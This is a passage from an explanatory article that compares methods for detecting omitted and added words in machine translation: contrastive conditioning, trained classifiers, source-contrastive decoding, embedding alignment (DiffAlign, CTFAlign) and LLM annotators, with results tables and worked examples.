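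Many false alarms about omissions involved words that don't need a translation. "In the next few days" became *in den nächsten Tagen*, literally "in the next days", which is normal German. The program flagged "few", presumably because removing it makes the English match the German word for word, which makes the German more probable.

The linguists' explanations suggest that differences in syntax contributed to the false alarms for additions. "He added" became *Er fügte hinzu*, and the program flagged *hinzu* as superfluous, but it is half of the verb *hinzufügen* ("to add"), which German splits in two. Nothing in the English corresponds to *hinzu* by itself, so deleting it does little to lower the probability of the source. The same translation wrongly renders "backfired" as *abgefeuert* ("fired"), but that mistake is neither an omission nor an addition. Some false alarms had no visible cause.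 The linguist who checked a flagged phrase in "The US accused Iran of causing the attack and imposed new sanctions on Iran" found nothing that might have triggered it.

Some of the wrong labels still marked real translation errors. More than 10% of the phrases flagged as additions in Chinese–English were other accuracy errors, such as mistranslations. This makes sense because a wrong word can make the source less probable, just as an extra word can.

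### Speed and use in post-editing

Contrastive conditioning is slower than the supervised model because the evaluator has to score a sentence once for every deletion. Checking for both kinds of error took an average of 30 scores per sentence in English–German and 44 in Chinese–English. Vamvas and Sennrich timed two English–German examples on the same kind of graphics card:

| Task | Short sentence | Long sentence (40 source tokens) |
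|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 25 ms | 25 ms |
| Contrastive conditioning | 83 ms | 365 ms |
| Contrastive conditioning without the parser's time | 38 ms | 239 ms |
| Translating the sentence | 254 ms | 861 ms |

Vamvas and Sennrich describe their method as up to ten times slower than the supervised model. That is true without the parser, but with it the method took nearly fifteen times as long as the supervised model on the long sentence. This was still less than half the time needed to translate the sentence, since scoring a finished text is much quicker than generating one token by token. A faster parser, a shorter list of phrases, or scoring several translations at once would reduce the time further.

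Vamvas and Sennrich proposed the method to help translators and post-editors, who correct machine translations and find it tedious to search for missing content. At the precision the linguists measured, a post-editor would check about three highlighted phrases for each real omission in English–German and about seven in Chinese–English. For each real addition, they would check more than forty in English–German and more than eighty in Chinese–English. They would also still have to read the unhighlighted text, because in the MQM test the method missed about four out of five English–German segments with an omission.

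Vamvas and Sennrich called the omission results encouraging but said that the addition results, from both their own method and the supervised model, had limited practical use. They recommended user studies to find out whether the highlighted phrases help professional translators.

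## Later tests and later uses of the idea

Vamvas and Sennrich published their code, so other researchers could test contrastive conditioning against their own detectors. Bao, Wan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Fine-Grained Information*, with a stricter task that required a detector to mark the exact words a translation had dropped or added. They scored the results word by word.

### A comparison by another group

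Bao and colleagues' own detector is a classifier that reads the source and the translation together and labels each word as correct or wrong. They trained it on about 300,000 sentence pairs with artificial errors. To make an error, they took a good translation pair and had a language model insert plausible extra words into one of the sentences. Inserting words into the translation creates an addition error, while inserting them into the source creates an omission because the translation leaves them out.

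Classifiers trained on such data can learn to rely on whether each sentence sounds natural and hardly compare the two. To discourage this, Bao and colleagues also gave the classifier each sentence alone during training, and pushed its predictions for the pair away from its predictions for the single sentences. This raised its average F1 from 24.2 to 29.8.

The table gives F1 scores in percent. TransQuest is a quality estimation model that marks words as good or bad without naming the type of error.

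| Detector | Additions, Chinese–English | Omissions, Chinese–English | Additions, English–German | Omissions, English–German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.2 | 22.6 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| TransQuest | 2.8 | 25.2 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 7.9 |
| Contrastive conditioning | 14.2 | 32.7 | 15.3 | 18.2 | 20.1 |
| Bao and colleagues' classifier | 18.1 | 39.5 | 42.0 | 19.4 | 29.8 |

(The paper prints 1.2 for TransQuest on English–German omissions, but its precision of 0.1% and recall of 100% give 0.2, which also fits the average.)

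Contrastive conditioning scored well above random guessing and TransQuest but about ten points below the new classifier. More than two thirds of that gap came from English–German additions. The classifier led by seven points on Chinese–English omissions and by only one on English–German omissions.

The English–German columns are also the least reliable. They are based on 1,055 sentences with additions and only 65 with omissions, whereas in the 2022 test omissions were about three times as common as additions. Bao and colleagues noticed that the annotators of the Chinese–English data sometimes marked an omission in the translation instead of the source, and hired professionals to relabel those cases. They didn't relabel the English–German data, so some omissions there may be missing or mislabelled.

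The underlying model also mattered a lot. A classifier that Bao and colleagues trained on the same artificial errors but built on mBART averaged only 17.9. This was slightly worse than contrastive conditioning, which uses a translation model from the mBART family and needs no examples of errors.

These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2022, because the two tests measure different things. An F1 of 18.2 here could represent better or worse performance than the 2022 F1 of 20.4 for English–German omissions. Bao and colleagues kept only sentences with at least one coverage error, which makes the task easier, because most of the 2022 segments had no coverage errors and could only produce false alarms. But they also required the right words to be flagged, whereas in 2022 a flag anywhere in the segment was enough, and this makes the task harder. They also gave a wrong word more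 weight when more annotators had marked it, and they changed the Chinese–English labels.

In 2022 the addition flags were hardly better than chance, but here they did better. In Chinese–English, 10.0% of the words that contrastive conditioning flagged as additions were real additions, against 1.1% for random guessing. In English–German it was 25.0% against 4.9%, though the mislabelling problem makes that result hard to interpret. Word-level scoring may explain the difference from 2022, because it gives more weight to long additions, which are probably easier to find than a single superfluous word.

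### Removing the whole source

Both tests covered only two language pairs. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 translation directions, some with little training data, such as English–Yoruba and English–Kashmiri. Human annotators marked omissions and hallucinations (words in the translation with no connection to the source) in the output of a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual translation model.

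Dale and colleagues didn't run the 2022 algorithm. They tested a simpler relative of it that removes the entire source instead of one phrase. For each word (strictly, each token) in the translation, they computed

$$\log p(y_i \mid X, y_{<i}) - \log p(y_i \mid \varnothing, y_{<i})$$

where ∅ is an empty source sentence. If the source supports a word, the word should be much more probable with the source than without it. One of their examples is the English "Bye," which NLLB translated as "Hasta luego, amigo." The English supports *Hasta luego* ("see you later"). It does nothing for *amigo* ("friend"), so one would expect that word to be about as probable after *Hasta luego* whether the model sees the English or not. To look for omissions, they swapped the two languages and scored the source words instead.

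They measured accuracy with ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every wrong word is paired with every correct word, ROC AUC is the share of pairs in which the detector gives the wrong word the more suspicious score, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For example, suppose a detector gives two hallucinated words suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct words 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a hallucinated word with a correct one, and the detector ranks one pair wrongly (0.4 against 0.6), so its ROC AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Unlike F1, ROC AUC doesn't require choosing a score above which words are flagged.

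The difference between the two log-probabilities was a better signal of hallucinations in high-resource languages than the ordinary log-probability. This supports the idea behind contrastive conditioning only indirectly, because deleting everything is a much cruder comparison than deleting one phrase.

ALTI detected both hallucinated and omitted words better than the probability-based signals did, and combining it with them worked better still. It uses the translation model's internals to estimate how much each source word contributed to each word of the output. A translated word that draws little on the source is probably a hallucination, and a source word that contributed little to the translation has probably been left out. However, ALTI requires access to the internals of the system that produced the translation, so it can't check the output of a commercial service.

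### Do artificial errors mislead?

Dale and colleagues also argue that data with artificial errors are unlikely to help in evaluating detection methods, and they mention the 2022 paper as an example of work with artificial omissions.

Dale and colleagues' evidence comes from a version of the translation model NLLB that they deliberately damaged. They multiplied the output of the components that carry information from the source to the translation by 0.3, so the model relied less on the source and made more errors. They had people annotate these translations in the same way as the natural ones and compared how well several detectors ranked whole sentences.

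| Detector | Hallucinations, natural | Hallucinations, damaged model | Omissions, natural | Omissions, damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| ALTI, contributions to the translated words | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| ALTI, contributions of the source words | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| XNLI, a test of whether each sentence implies the other | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

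The detectors rank differently on natural translations than on the damaged model's. Ordinary log-probability detects natural hallucinations better than ALTI does, but ALTI is better at detecting the damaged model's hallucinations. ALTI is clearly the best detector of omissions in natural translations, but XNLI outperforms it on the damaged model's. These reversals remained when Dale and colleagues matched the two sets of translations by language, text source and type of error.

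This is good evidence against using damaged models, but it doesn't apply directly to the 2022 data, because Vamvas and Sennrich never interfered with a translation model. They made their artificial omissions by having an ordinary system translate shortened sources. Dale and colleagues worry in particular that a model's internal signals might not be informative about errors it was forced to make, but Vamvas and Sennrich didn't force their model to make errors.

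The warning is correct at least for the 2022 data, where the method with the higher F1 score on artificial omissions had the lower score on real ones. But Vamvas and Sennrich used real errors for their main test, so their conclusions don't depend on the artificial ones.

Bao and colleagues' classifier learned only from artificial errors and did fairly well on real ones, so the poor results of the 2022 supervised model don't prove that this kind of training can't work. The results seem to depend heavily on how the errors are made and what unintended patterns the classifier can learn from them.

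### From finding errors to preventing them

If a translation is about as probable given some unrelated sentence as it is given the real source, it is probably a hallucination. A detector can use this fact after the translation is finished, but a translation system can also use it while choosing its words. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, built this into the search for a translation. In source-contrastive decoding, the program looks for words that are probable given the true source X and improbable given a random other sentence X′ from the same document. It tries to minimize

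$$s(Y, X) = \sum_{i=1}^{|Y|} -\log\big(p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X) - \lambda\, p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X')\big)$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Sennrich and colleagues used 0.7. Suppose one candidate for the next word has a probability of 0.5 given the true source and also 0.5 given the random sentence. Its adjusted value is 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.15. Another candidate has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, which gives 0.4 − 0.07 = 0.33. An ordinary system would prefer the first word, but here the second one wins because it depends more on what the source sentence means. (These probabilities are invented.)

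Sennrich and colleagues tested two multilingual models, SMaLL-100 and the 418-million-parameter version of M2M-100, on 57 translation directions, most of them between languages with little training data. They counted a translation as bad if it scored below 10 out of 100 on chrF2, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. This rough test can't distinguish a hallucination from a translation into the wrong language.

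They therefore combined the method with language-contrastive decoding, which penalizes words that would be probable if the user had asked for a translation into a different language. The table shows the share of bad translations.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Source-contrastive | Source- and language-contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100 | 7.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| SMaLL-100 | 5.6% | 2.5% | 1.8% |

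The 67% to 83% reduction reported in the abstract is for the two methods together. Source-contrastive decoding alone removed 67% of the bad translations for M2M-100 and 55% for SMaLL-100, a large effect for a method that requires no retraining and no second model. A single random sentence gave nearly the full benefit, and using three raised the average chrF2 score by only another 0.1 points.

The method has drawbacks, however. With M2M-100, source-contrastive decoding alone increased the number of translations that mistakenly came out in English from 260 to 375, out of 57,684. Adding the language penalty cut this to 88. The method as it stands is also useful mainly where a system is weak. Among English, German and French, where ordinary decoding produced practically no bad translations, the average chrF2 score fell by about half a point for both models. Sennrich and colleagues used the same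 λ everywhere and suggest that one could adjust the penalty or switch it off for particular directions.

Unlike contrastive conditioning, source-contrastive decoding also requires control of the translation system. A random sentence is the wrong contrast for an ordinary omission, because a translation whose only error is leaving out "after landing" still fits its own source far better than an unrelated one.

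### Comparing words directly

For coverage errors, the Zurich group later tried a method that doesn't use translation probabilities. DiffAlign, which they introduced in 2023, uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words in context. In a good multilingual model, words with similar meanings have similar embeddings even when they belong to different languages. DiffAlign compares each word with every word in the other text and finds the closest match:

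$$\text{difference}(x_i) = 1 - \max_j S_{ij}$$

Here S_ij is the similarity between word i in one text and word j in the other. If the closest German word to "landing" has a similarity of 0.3, then "landing" gets a difference score of 0.7 and may be missing from the translation. Scoring the words of the translation the same way finds possible additions. This method needs no parser and doesn't have to score the sentence again for every deleted phrase.

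Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2024) had a similar idea in *OTTAWA*. They added an artificial "null" word that can pair with any word lacking a good match, and counted the unmatched words. On the HalOmi translations, their method was competitive with the best earlier detectors.

Looking for the closest match works less well in long documents. An article about airports may use the word for "landing" ten times, so if the translation omits it once, the program can still find a close match several paragraphs away. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, address this with CTFAlign, which narrows the search before looking for matches:

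1. It divides each document into two halves and computes the average similarity between the halves.
2. It keeps the combinations that match best, along with some neighbouring ones as a safety margin, and rules out the rest.
3. It cuts the remaining blocks in half and repeats the process until the blocks are single tokens.

A word can then match only words in roughly corresponding parts of the other document.

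Wastl and colleagues tested this on translations from a 2024 competition that professional translators had annotated under the MQM scheme. The table shows ROC AUC for individual tokens in whole documents.

| Error and language pair | DiffAlign | DiffAlign with CTFAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions, English–German | 0.831 | 0.867 |
| Additions, English–German | 0.843 | 0.863 |
| Omissions, Japanese–Chinese | 0.733 | 0.788 |
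| Additions, Japanese–Chinese | 0.763 | 0.771 |

Much of the improvement makes up for what DiffAlign loses on long texts. When Wastl and colleagues gave DiffAlign short segments of the English–German translations, it scored 0.856 on omissions. CTFAlign scored only slightly higher on whole documents, at 0.867, but it doesn't require anyone to split the documents and match up the segments.

Additions are no longer clearly harder to find than omissions, which is encouraging because the 2022 method did so badly on additions. But Wastl and colleagues didn't include contrastive conditioning in the comparison, so their results don't show which approach is more accurate. When errors are rare, a detector with a high ROC AUC can also raise many false alarms. If a translation drops 100 words from a 10,000-word document, a detector that flags 80 of them and 20% of the other 9,900 words ranks words quite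 well, but fewer than 4% of its flags are correct.

### Asking a large language model

The most obvious alternative today is to ask a large language model to list the errors in a translation, given the source. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, tested four models this way on English–German and Chinese–English translations from 2023. Each translation already had three independent sets of human MQM annotations. They counted a match when the model and a human marked overlapping text with the same type of error, and they measured agreement between the humans in the same way.

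| F1 for agreement with human annotators | Omissions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Other human annotators | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Gemini came fairly close to the humans, while the other three were far behind. Agreement among the humans is low enough that a quite good detector could still score poorly against any one of them. Almaghout and colleagues point out that the 2023 annotations might have been in the models' training data, which may have raised their scores.

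None of these four is among the best models available now, and newer ones probably do better. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared several models with professional annotators on 225 translated test questions in nine languages. GPT-5.2 reached an average F1 of 0.55, against 0.15 for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini and 0.28 for xCOMET-XXL, a specialized quality estimation model. However, these scores cover all kinds of translation errors, and GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages.
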